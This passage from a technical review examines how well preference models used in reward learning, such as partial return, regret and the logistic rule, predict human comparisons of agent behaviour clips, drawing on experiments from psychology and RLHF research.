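| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

The regret model predicts people's answers better than the partial return model, but neither predicts them very well. The partial return model's loss is about 11 per cent lower than the loss from guessing, and the regret model's is about 17 per cent lower. Allowing for a fixed share of purely random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved none of the models.

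No model could eliminate all of the remaining loss. The analysis treats an answer of "same" as half a choice for each clip, so even a model that predicts it perfectly has a loss of 0.69 on that answer. People also disagree with each other and with themselves. It is hard to tell how much of the loss this accounts for, because the study has fewer than 1.5 answers per pair on average. Part of the rest may arise because Knox and colleagues designed the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most places. The model uses exact state values, whereas the participants had to estimate them.

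The regret model gives the start value, the partial return and the end value weights of −1, 1 and 1, while the partial return model gives them 0, 1 and 0. The weights that best fitted people's judgements, shown in the last row of the table and scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave where the van ended up almost as much weight as the regret model does, but gave where it started only about half as much.

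Suppose each step scores −1. One van starts two steps from its destination and moves one step away, while another starts ten steps from its destination and moves one step closer. Only the first driver made a mistake, so the regrets are 2 and 0, but the first van is still much closer to its destination. A viewer who ignored the starting points would add the step taken to the steps remaining and score the vans at −1 − 3 = −4 and −1 − 9 = −10. A viewer who made half the full allowance for the starting points would score them at −3 and −5, which still puts the first van ahead. If the participants weighed the starting points this way, they were not judging only the decisions, but also giving the driver some credit for good fortune.

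### Later groups from the same researchers

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to shift people's answers towards one model or the other. Their control groups, whom they did not try to influence, provide more evidence of how people choose. The table shows how often each model predicted the participants' answers when the researchers left out the noise.

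| Experiment from which the control group comes | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying scores beside the clips | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Teaching a rule for choosing | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Teaching a rule, then changing to a space map | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |

Regret did better in all four groups. The first group's training showed them the "opportunity cost" of their own driving, which is another name for regret, and this may have influenced them. But the second group's training displayed only the score so far, which is the partial return, and regret still had an advantage of 15 percentage points. Part of that advantage may come from ties. When two clips both cost $3, the partial return model predicts no preference, whereas the regret model often predicts one.

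The results from these groups can't confirm the finding about start values, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paired clips that began in the same place. The start value therefore cancels, and the regret model reduces to partial return plus end value. Three of the groups are also very small. The results are not an independent replication either, because the team overlaps with the one that proposed the model.

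In the same experiments, ten people learned to choose the path with the higher score so far, and ten others learned to choose the path with the higher "biggest possible final score", which adds the end value to the score so far. The researchers then asked how often they had agreed with their rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The first group averaged 4.2 and the second 6.3. People apparently found looking ahead the more sensible way to judge.

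### What the result counts against

The delivery study is not evidence against adding, because regret is also a sum over steps. Knox and colleagues (2023) write both models as a single formula that adds up some function g of each step. In the partial return model, g is the step's reward, and in the regret model, it is the step's regret with the sign reversed. The models therefore differ in what they assume people add up.

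The experiments on dinners, noises and cold water therefore raise most of the same problems for the regret model as for sums of reward. A viewer who judges a clip by its worst moment, or who wants good events evenly spread, violates both models. The robot version of the lobster dinner would test both at once, because the shared final burst of progress adds the same reward and the same regret to each clip.

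Because both models are sums, researchers can tell them apart only if they know the reward. A learner that can give any reward to any step can set each step's reward to minus its regret and reproduce the choices of someone who judges by regret. Likewise, a viewer who counts progress towards the destination as good in itself is adding up rewards, but not the rewards that the researchers taught. The training in the delivery study was therefore essential, because it let Knox and colleagues compare the models using known rewards. In ordinary reward learning nobody knows the rewards, so a good fit for the sum of some learned rewards is little evidence of whether people look ahead.

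Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, see signs of looking ahead even in the rewards learned in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, which they say seem to include rewards the agent had yet to earn. That would fit Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that human answers give a better-shaped reward, although better shaping could have other causes.

The training also limits how far the result generalises. Participants were told to care about the final financial outcome and had practised by driving deliveries themselves, so they had good reason to consider whether the van was getting closer to its destination. Christiano and colleagues instead told their contractors to judge only by the events they saw. Contractors who follow that instruction may fit the partial return model better than the delivery participants did.

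The delivery study rules out the possibility that the end of a clip matters only because people give extra weight to the last moment when they remember an episode. On an ordinary road, a final move costs $1 whether it takes the van towards the destination or away from it, so extra weight on the last reward would not favour either move. To prefer the move towards the destination, a viewer has to care about how useful the van's final position is for getting there.

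The regret model also doesn't require anyone to calculate a regret for every step. Because the intermediate values cancel, a viewer can get the same answer by comparing the van's position at the start and end of the clip and allowing for the costs along the way. When every move costs the same, the viewer only needs to see how much closer the van got. A person could plausibly do this in a few seconds, and the standard model has no similarly quick process.

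The cancellation also means that the delivery study can't separate the quality of the decisions from the improvement in prospects, because the two are equal in a task without chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated them in an experiment with tunnels. A van that entered one tunnel came out of another at random, which was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. A model of what happened, including where the van came out, matched 67.8 per cent of the control group's answers, and a model of whether the gamble was a good one matched 65.9 per cent. With ten people, that difference is too small to favour either model. The evidence that people care about where the agent is heading is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they ignore luck when judging its choices.

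### Whose expectations count

The regret model assumes that the person judging knows the best available action and what it leads to. Marklund and Van Roy consider this unrealistic, since one reason for building AI systems is to get help with decisions that people can't make well themselves. Their alternative scores a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score(clip) = partial return + V(end)

Here V is the viewer's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to the edge of a grid, and in clip B it takes two steps. A viewer who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, even though B takes an extra step. A viewer who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

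Suppose the viewer wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and picks A. A learner that uses the regret model with a correct map may account for the preference for going left by inferring that the left edge is rewarding in itself. With the bootstrapped return, it can attribute the choice to the viewer's expectations. Marklund and Van Roy support their model with axioms and simulated choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the model again for choices between partial trajectories.

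<br>

The bootstrapped return, unlike regret, does not adjust for where a clip starts. In the delivery data, the fitted weight on the start value was about half of what regret requires, almost exactly between the two models. No comparable human data show whether people's mistaken expectations affect their choices in the way Marklund and Van Roy suggest, though it would be surprising if they had no effect. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) calls partial return and regret the "two mainstream preference models", which describes what researchers use and is not a finding about people.

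A viewer's expectations may also depend on who is acting. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishments such as scolding or a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

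Each dog made three trips. The dogs behaved as described on the first two, but all of them took the detour on the third. The experiment tested how people would score the first step of the third trip, which was identical in all three groups.

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. A fixed reward for each step can't produce this pattern. Regret can't either, because it compares the step with the best route, which is the same whatever the dog did before. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people score an action by how much better or worse it is than the learner's current behaviour. If three actions lead to totals of 1, 2 and 3, the middle one scores 1 when the learner usually takes the worst action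 and −1 when it usually takes the best.

That explains the praise for the formerly bad dog but not all of the results. A dog that was alright before and is alright again has neither improved nor got worse, so its score should be about zero. Its score was instead the lowest of the three, though not reliably lower than the good dog's. Perhaps people punished the dog for failing to improve. They were trying to teach it, and a teacher may scold a pupil for work that an impartial judge would call acceptable.

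Comparing clips is closer to judging than to teaching, and it makes the viewer's answers depend less on the agent's usual performance. If two clips show the same agent starting from the same state, its usual performance from there raises or lowers both scores equally, so it cancels. The future that the viewer imagines after each clip does not cancel. The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on, so ending a clip with the robot at the top of the stairs is no worse than ending it in the middle of the room, as long as a perfect robot would do equally well from either place. But a viewer who has seen this robot fall down the stairs has good reason to prefer the clip that ends in the middle of the room.

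## The logistic rule for noisy comparisons and its tests

People do not always give the same answer about a clip, however they value it. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites several experiments in which people chose differently when faced with the same options repeatedly. The closer two options are in value, the closer the choices come to an even split. This holds for the brightness of lights and the loudness of sounds, where one answer is correct, and also for favourite colours and small bets.

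A model of choice therefore needs a rule that turns a difference in value into a probability. The randomness may come from imprecise perception, from tastes that shift from moment to moment, or from pooling people who disagree. The analyst has to assume a distribution for it, whatever its source. Suppose a viewer sees clip A as better by 1 point on 70 per cent of occasions and clip B as better by 3 points on the other 30 per cent. The viewer picks A 70 per cent of the time, although B is better on average by 0.2 points.

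The logistic rule excludes such cases by assuming that the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution for every pair. Choices alone can't confirm this assumption, because nobody observes the values directly, yet it can determine what analysts conclude from those choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention one data set on risky choices that counted against expected utility theory when the analysts assumed equal noise for every pair, but not when they let the noise vary.

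### Three derivations

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from an axiom about choice from a set of any size: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Take some option z as a yardstick, and let v(x) be the odds of choosing x over z. In any set that contains z, the probability of x is then v(x) times the probability of z. Since all the probabilities must sum to 1,

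P(x) = v(x) / (sum of v over all the options)

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual next step, which is to bring reward into Luce's formula by making v an exponential function of reward. If only differences in reward matter, adding the same amount to two rewards must leave the ratio of their v's unchanged, and among continuous functions only exponentials have this property. With v = exp(βR) and two clips, the formula becomes the logistic rule.

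A different derivation assumes that the viewer always picks the clip that seems better at that moment, but that each impression is the clip's true value plus a random error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this version. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also called an extreme-value distribution because it approximates the largest of many random draws. We can derive the logistic rule by converting each impression I into a waiting time exp(−I/τ), where τ is the scale of the errors, so that a better impression means a shorter wait. With Gumbel errors, each wait behaves like the time until a Geiger counter next clicks, and the counter for a clip of value R clicks at an average rate of exp(R/τ). The probability that clip A's counter clicks before the other clip's is A's share of their combined rate.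 This is again Luce's formula, with β = 1/τ.

The third derivation describes the process of deciding. A viewer gathers evidence in small steps, each of which favours A with probability q and B otherwise, and chooses the first clip to get k steps ahead. Every sequence of steps that ends in a choice of A can be turned into one that ends in a choice of B by switching which clip each step favours. The first sequence has k more steps for A than for B, so it is (q/(1−q))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds of choosing A over B. If each step favours A with probability 0.6 and the viewer waits for a lead of three, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1.

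Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the continuous version, called a diffusion model. Evidence drifts at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations on top, until it reaches a bound at +a or −a. The probability of choosing A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a [R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the logistic rule with β = 2a. A cautious viewer sets the bounds further apart and makes fewer errors. For a difference of 1, the probability of picking the better clip is 0.73 when a is 0.5 and 0.88 when a is 1. The model also predicts how long each choice takes, so some researchers collect response times as extra data.

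The agreement between the derivations gives little support for the rule, because each relies on an assumption that could fail for clips: that the odds don't depend on the other options, that the errors for the two clips are independent, or that the viewer uses the same bounds for every question.

### Thurstone's model and similar clips

Thurstone assumed normal errors instead of Gumbel ones. That change alone matters little, as the probabilities of 0.76 and 0.73 for the robot clips suggested. A more important difference is that Thurstone's full law lets the errors for two options be correlated. In the form that Bewley and Lecue give,

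P(A preferred to B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(C(A,A) + C(B,B) − 2C(A,B)) )

Here μ is a clip's average impression, C(A,A) and C(B,B) are the variances of the two impressions, C(A,B) is their covariance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose both clips show the robot taking the same route past the same furniture, but in B it stops one unit short. If the viewer finds the route risky today, their impressions of both clips fall together and the comparison is unaffected. If each error has a variance of 1 and A's value is higher by 1, the viewer picks A 76 per cent of the time when the errors are uncorrelated, but 99 per cent of the time when their correlation is 0.9. The logistic rule gives the same probability in both cases, as does Thurstone's Case V in its usual form, which assumes that the difference between the two impressions has the same spread for every pair.

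Amos Tversky and Edward Russo reported in 1969 that people can tell more easily which of two figures is larger when the figures have similar shapes. The reasoning carries over to clips, because when two clips have most of their events in common, the viewer only has to judge the events that differ.

### What the rule forbids in pairs

Under the logistic rule, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If viewers pick A over B 70 per cent of the time, the odds are 2.33 to 1. If they also pick B over C 70 per cent of the time, the odds of A against C must be 2.33², or 5.4 to 1. Dong and colleagues state the same condition in logarithms. For any three options, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero.

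This is a very exact requirement, and researchers have mostly tested looser ones. The table shows what each requires in this example.

| Condition | How often viewers must pick A over C |
|---|---|
| Logistic rule | 84% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity: at least as often as in either of the other two comparisons | 70% or more |
| Weak stochastic transitivity: at least half the time | 50% or more |
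| Changing rankings: each choice follows some consistent ranking, but the ranking may differ between choices | 40% or more |

The last figure follows because A ranks above B 70 per cent of the time and B ranks above C 70 per cent of the time, so both must be true at least 40 per cent of the time. Whenever both are true, A ranks above C.

Similarity between options can by itself violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose clips X, Y and Z are worth 3, 2 and 1, each with an error variance of 1. X and Y show the same route, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while Z shows a different route and its errors are independent. Thurstone's formula then gives 99 per cent for X over Y, 76 per cent for Y over Z and 92 per cent for X over Z. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 99 per cent. The values are consistent, and the better clip in each pair is preferred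 more than half the time. But a learner that uses the logistic rule to infer differences in value from error rates would estimate the gap between X and Y as nearly four times the gap between Y and Z, although the two gaps are equal.

### Tversky's gambles

Violations of weak stochastic transitivity are more serious, because then no assignment of values can predict even which clip of each pair wins more often. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such violations with five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so gamble e offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average payoff rose from $1.46 for gamble a to $1.83 for gamble e. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see.

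Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weeks, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five in Tversky's tests.

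One participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent. By the logistic rule, this person should have chosen a over e more than 99 per cent of the time, but did so only 15 per cent of the time.

Tversky had picked the participants for this tendency, so the results do not show how common it is. Another 36 students, unscreened, took a short version of the test, and 13 of them met the criterion used to select the original eight. People who tossed a coin for every answer would meet it about 16 per cent of the time, or roughly six in 36. When Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances, six students met the criterion, and when the gaps between the prizes shrank to 10 cents, eight did. The pattern therefore depends heavily on the spacing of the options.

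In another experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants, whose scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill appeared as a chart. Tversky again selected the 15 who showed the pattern and gave them new applicants, with scores spaced according to their earlier answers. Of all sets of three applicants, 31 per cent produced a cycle. Transitive preferences with random error would have produced about 20 per cent, and a rule of ignoring small differences in ability about 30 per cent. However, the instructions said that ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which practically recommended ignoring small differences.

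Tversky explained both results by the way people compare options. They may judge the difference on each feature in turn and add up these judgements, instead of working out a total for each option. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this method guarantees transitive choices only if every difference counts in proportion to its size, a condition that people break when they ignore small differences.

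Clips could easily meet the conditions for a cycle. For example, each of five clips might be slightly faster and slightly rougher than the one before. A viewer who can't see the change in roughness between neighbouring clips would prefer the faster one in each pair, but then prefer the smooth first clip to the rough last one. Tversky expected people to evaluate options separately when they see one option at a time, and feature by feature when the display presents the features one after another. Bewley and Lecue played two clips side by side to keep the order of viewing from affecting the answers, but this may also make it easier to compare speed with speed and bumps with bumps. That would be a disadvantage of the format, though nobody appears to have tested it with clips.

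### The re-analysis

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute Tversky's conclusion on two grounds. The first is that Tversky's significance tests used the wrong reference distribution. When Iverson and Falmagne applied the right one in 1985, only one participant's violation remained significant.

The second objection concerns the meaning of a cycle. Suppose a person is in one of three moods, each a third of the time, and ranks the options ABC in the first, BCA in the second and CAB in the third. This person picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. The majority choices go round in a circle, but every single choice follows a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test only for changing rankings, the last condition in the table above. For any three options, this means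 that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one such inequality, but only one did so by clearly more than chance would allow. Regenwetter and colleagues then reran the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's original set in 2007 dollars, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Two of the 54 resulting sets of answers, both from the same student, broke the inequalities significantly. Chance alone could produce that many at the 5 per cent level. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it detected 77 per cent of simulated violators.

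This is a good defence of transitive preferences, but it does not support the logistic rule. The rule is a special case of changing rankings, so answers can pass the test and still be far from logistic. Tversky's participant who picked a over e 15 per cent of the time is an example, since the logistic rule implies over 99 per cent. That person's answers broke six of the inequalities, but by so little that chance could explain it (p = 0.34), so changing rankings can account for them.

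Changing rankings also describe a group of people with fixed but different opinions. If three contractors have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, their pooled answers form a cycle even if none of them makes an error. Dong and colleagues point out that no single reward function can fit such data. Reward learning often pools the answers of several people, so its data can contain such cycles.

Other researchers still find cycles in individuals. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's gambling task and fit a simplified model of feature-by-feature comparison to each person's choices. They report that many people violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, drew on a paradox about lotteries. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally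 likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three average 5, but the first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third five times in nine, and the third beats the first five times in nine. Someone who prefers the lottery more likely to win will therefore have cyclic preferences. With lotteries designed this way, cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after Butler and Pogrebna allowed for transitive preferences with noise.

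Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, reviewed several decades of such work on principles ranging from perfect consistency to weak stochastic transitivity. They conclude that people's violations are systematic and that many are connected. For reward learning, the strong condition is more of a worry than the weak one. The clearest violations of the weak condition came from options that experimenters had designed to produce them, and a random selection of clips may contain few. The strong condition fails if some pairs are easier to compare than others with the same difference in value. That is likely in almost any collection of clips, since some pairs will show nearly the same behaviour and others will have little in common.

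### Effects that need a third option

For sets of three or more options, Luce's axiom also requires that adding an option leave the odds between the others unchanged. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or the constant ratio rule. Three well-known effects contradict it. Researchers define these effects in conflicting ways (*Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, 2023), but robot clips can illustrate the usual versions.

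In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. If a fast clip competes with a careful one, adding a second fast clip mainly hurts the first fast clip. In the asymmetric dominance effect, an existing option becomes more popular when a new option is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than the other existing option. For example, adding a clip that is as careful as the careful one but slower may help the careful clip. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new, more extreme option puts it in the middle. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, notes that all three effects violate simple scalability, the principle that each option has a strength that does not depend on the rest of the set. The logistic rule is one of many models that follow this principle.

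These findings are relevant when an experimenter asks for the best of several clips, and when a robot learns from a demonstration, which most methods treat as a choice among every possible path. They are not direct evidence against the rule for pairs, because a comparison of two clips has no third option.

### Near-duplicate paths

For demonstrations, the usual model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(R). Bobu and colleagues show how this goes wrong when many paths are nearly the same. If a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the two paths are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If there are two more paths on the right that barely differ from the first one on that side, the model gives each of the four paths 25 per cent. The probability of going left is therefore halved, although the person still faces much the same choice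 between left and right.

The example has four paths, but real movement has a continuum of them, and some regions contain more paths than others. A robot arm has many similar ways to swing through open space but few ways to pass between two objects. The model predicts too much movement through open space simply because there are more paths there.

Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

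P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (sum of the path's similarities to all paths, including itself)

The model is called LESS, for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections. Similarity follows a bell curve, highest when two paths have identical features and falling as their features move apart. If the three right-hand paths count as identical, the similarities add up to 3 for each of them and 1 for the left path. Each right-hand path then gets a third of a full weight, and the left path's probability returns to 50 per cent.

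To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle, one good path on each side and a bad path straight through the middle. Of those who chose a good path, 47.5 per cent went left. The other group saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right, which were as short as the good paths and had as many turns. The usual model predicted from the first group's choices that 23 per cent would go left in the second grid, while LESS predicted no change. The observed figure was 41 per cent.

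The result differed statistically significantly from the usual model's prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But the second group had only 37 people, who each made one choice, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 57 per cent. The researchers also assumed that the three right-hand paths were interchangeable, whereas participants somewhat favoured one of them. The study is fairly good evidence that people do not count near-duplicates as separate options, but weak evidence for the exact LESS formula.

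The correction also changes what a robot learns. When a demonstrated path lies in a crowded region, a robot using the usual model learns too little from it, because many similar paths could explain the same reward. When the path lies in a sparse region, the robot learns too much. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each model, learning worked better when the learner assumed the model that had generated the data. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because a computer can't list every possible path, the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths, and its conclusion can depend on the sample. In a task where the mug had to be kept away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the usual model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths there was no clear difference, but when the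 researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the usual model gave more consistent conclusions. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the researchers could not tell which model was more accurate.

LESS reduces to the logistic rule when the only options are two clips. Similarity is symmetric, so LESS divides by the same sum for both clips, and the sum cancels. When there are many paths, LESS corrects for near-duplicates taking probability away from distinctive alternatives. Modelling the separate effect that similarity has in a pair, where it makes the better clip easier to pick out, requires something like Thurstone's covariance.

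### Skewed estimates and single mistakes

Bewley and Lecue first tried the Bradley-Terry model to give each trajectory an overall score, then used Thurstone's Case V instead. With both algorithms they tried, the Bradley-Terry model gave most trajectories a score close to zero and a few a score several orders of magnitude larger. A single wrong answer often reordered the ranking dramatically. Thurstone's model, fitted by least squares, gave a roughly normal spread of scores and was less sensitive to mistakes. They describe these results in an appendix, without figures.

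The problem probably doesn't come from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose a person mistakenly picks a clip that is worse by 6 points. The cross-entropy loss for this answer is 6.0 under the logistic rule with β = 1, and 11.4 under Thurstone's normal curve with σ = 1. A learner that minimises this loss would therefore adjust more to the mistake if it used Thurstone's curve.

The fitting methods are a more likely explanation. Standard Bradley-Terry algorithms estimate the strength v, not its logarithm R, and evenly spaced values of R look skewed when converted to v. A gap of 10 in R is a ratio of about 22,000 in v, and the appendix does not mention taking logarithms. Without some limit, these algorithms also push the score of a trajectory that wins every comparison towards infinity. Bewley and Lecue's least-squares method sets a limit by treating each answer as a probability of no more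 than 90 per cent. One comparison can then imply a difference of at most 1.28 on Thurstone's scale, however strong the true preference.

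## What judges' errors depend on

The logistic rule with a single β assumes that judges' errors are unbiased and have the same typical size, whether the clips last one second or ten and whether the judge is alert or drowsy. Experiments suggest that real errors depend on how much people have to add up, what they attend to and who is judging. Some errors are also consistently biased in one direction, so collecting more answers does not remove them.

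### Errors made while adding up

Psychologists study rough, rapid adding by showing people streams of numbers that go by too quickly for arithmetic. Tsetsos, Chater and Usher (2012), in *Salience driven value integration explains decision biases and preference reversal*, had people choose between such streams. According to *The influence of attention on value integration*, their choices could be accounted for by a leaky sum, in which earlier values fade as new ones arrive, so later ones count for more. People gave extra weight to either the high values or the low ones, depending on how the experimenters framed the task. If the same holds for clips, judges could weight progress and bumps differently when asked which robot did better than when asked which did worse.

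Spitzer, Waschke and Summerfield measured these weights in *Selective overweighting of larger magnitudes during noisy numerical comparison* (2017). Their 24 participants saw or heard ten numbers from 1 to 6, about three per second. Each number belonged to one of two categories, such as red and green, and participants had to say which category had the higher average. They were right 68 per cent of the time with written numbers and 70 per cent with spoken ones.

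To describe the errors, the researchers first put the numbers on an even scale X from −1 to 1. They then gave each one a decision value of (X + b)^k, keeping the sign of X + b. If b is 0 and k is 1, every number counts as it should. For written numbers, the best-fitting values averaged b = 0.44 and k = 1.95, which gives these decision values:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
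| Even scale | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Decision value | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 2.04 |

The difference between 5 and 6 counts about ten times as much as the difference between 2 and 3. A red 1 and a red 6 have the same average as a green 3 and a green 4, but the decision values add up to 1.71 for red and 0.48 for green, so people will tend to choose red. They are still adding up the steps, but with distorted values.

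The distortion may be a sensible response to noise. In simulations by Spitzer and colleagues, undistorted values gave the best accuracy when the adding was perfect, but a k above 1 did better when the adding was noisy. In a second experiment, 21 people sometimes had to track two comparisons at once, which raised the estimated noise from 1.33 to 4.80 and k from 1.60 to 3.40. In the standard model, rewards and noise are separate quantities, but the harder task changed both. By analogy, viewers might give dramatic events more weight when there is a lot to watch in a clip.

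Some of the apparent noise also turned out to be forgetting. When the researchers let the influence of earlier numbers fade in their model, the estimated noise for written numbers fell from 1.75 to 1.11. The standard model would count that forgetting as random error, although forgetting consistently gives more weight to the most recent events.

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) designed a task to measure how much error arises in the adding itself. On each trial, each of the 22 participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, called cards, and had to say which of two or three decks the cards came from. The cards in each deck clustered loosely around a particular tilt. The best strategy is to score each card by how strongly it favours each deck, add up the scores and choose the deck with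 the highest total. This strategy is close to the standard model of a judge, except that the task has a correct answer.

A person can make an error when seeing a card, when scoring it and adding the score to the total, or when turning the final total into an answer. The variance of people's choices around the ideal ones grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. The logistic rule with a fixed β does not fit this result, because it puts all the noise in the final answer, where the noise would not depend on the number of cards.

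Poor eyesight would also produce growing noise, but people saw the tilts too well for this to explain the results of a second experiment. Their threshold for telling tilts apart would have had to be about 21 degrees, and the researchers measured it directly at 2.4 degrees. Scoring and adding therefore caused most of the excess error. About two thirds of the error from scoring and adding came from imprecision rather than consistent bias, and people lost about 30 per cent of the information in each card through this imprecision.

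A later study from the same group, *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, 2022), also found a large gap. People were right 77 per cent of the time, while ideal inference would have been right 87 per cent of the time, even after allowing for errors of vision.

### Longer clips and noisier totals

If noise enters at every step, its effect depends on the length of the clip. Suppose a viewer adds up the steps of two clips and makes an independent error at each step, with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so for clips of n steps the difference between the two totals has an error variance of 2n and a standard deviation of √(2n). If the true totals differ by D and the errors are normal, the probability of choosing the better clip is

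P(correct) = Φ( D / √(2n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows what happens when the totals differ by 4.

| Steps in each clip | Standard deviation of the error | Probability of choosing the better clip | β that gives this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 92% | 0.61 |
| 25 | 7.1 | 71% | 0.23 |

No single β fits both rows. If half the answers come from each kind of pair, the compromise is a β of about 0.37, which predicts 82 per cent correct answers for both. The learner would then overestimate errors on the short clips and underestimate them on the long ones.

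People can still judge long clips well. Participants in the study by Drugowitsch and colleagues became more accurate with more cards, because each card also added evidence. If one robot is better than another by 1 point at every step, the totals differ by 4 after four steps and by 25 after 25, so accuracy rises from 92 per cent to over 99.9. Longer clips make people less accurate only when the difference in totals stays the same. This is the comparison that matters for β, because the logistic rule depends only on that difference.

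When every clip in a data set has the same length, β accounts for the effect of length on noise. A single β doesn't fit when lengths vary, for example because some clips end early with a fall, or when a researcher estimates β from short clips and uses it for long ones. If viewers made an independent error at each step, the standard deviation of the noise would be twice as large for Christiano and colleagues' longest robot clips (60 steps) as for their shortest (15 steps).

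Viewers more plausibly make errors at events, such as a bump or a sudden turn, than at each frame of a video, since nobody scores 60 frames separately. In that case, the number of events determines the noise in their judgements, and two clips of the same length can differ in how hard they are to judge.

The prediction also depends on people combining all the steps. A viewer who judges by the worst and last moments combines only two values however long the clip is, so this kind of noise need not grow with length. Experimenters could test whether people add up the steps by varying the clips' length while keeping the difference in totals fixed. If accuracy stayed the same, that would be evidence against adding.

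### What slow answers reveal

Choices contain little information about the strength of a clear preference. If viewers pick one clip every time, it might be slightly better than needed for that or enormously better. Response times can help, and the diffusion model of the logistic rule shows why. Let u be the difference in value, which sets the drift, and let the bounds be +a and −a as before. Counting a choice of clip A as +1 and a choice of clip B as −1, the model gives

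average choice = tanh(a·u)

average decision time = (a / u) · tanh(a·u)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. With a = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the predictions are:

| Difference in value | Picks the better clip | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

A learner would need thousands of choices to distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 6, but the decision time is half as long at 6 as at 3. Dividing the first formula by the second gives a simple estimate of u/a, which is the average choice divided by the average decision time.

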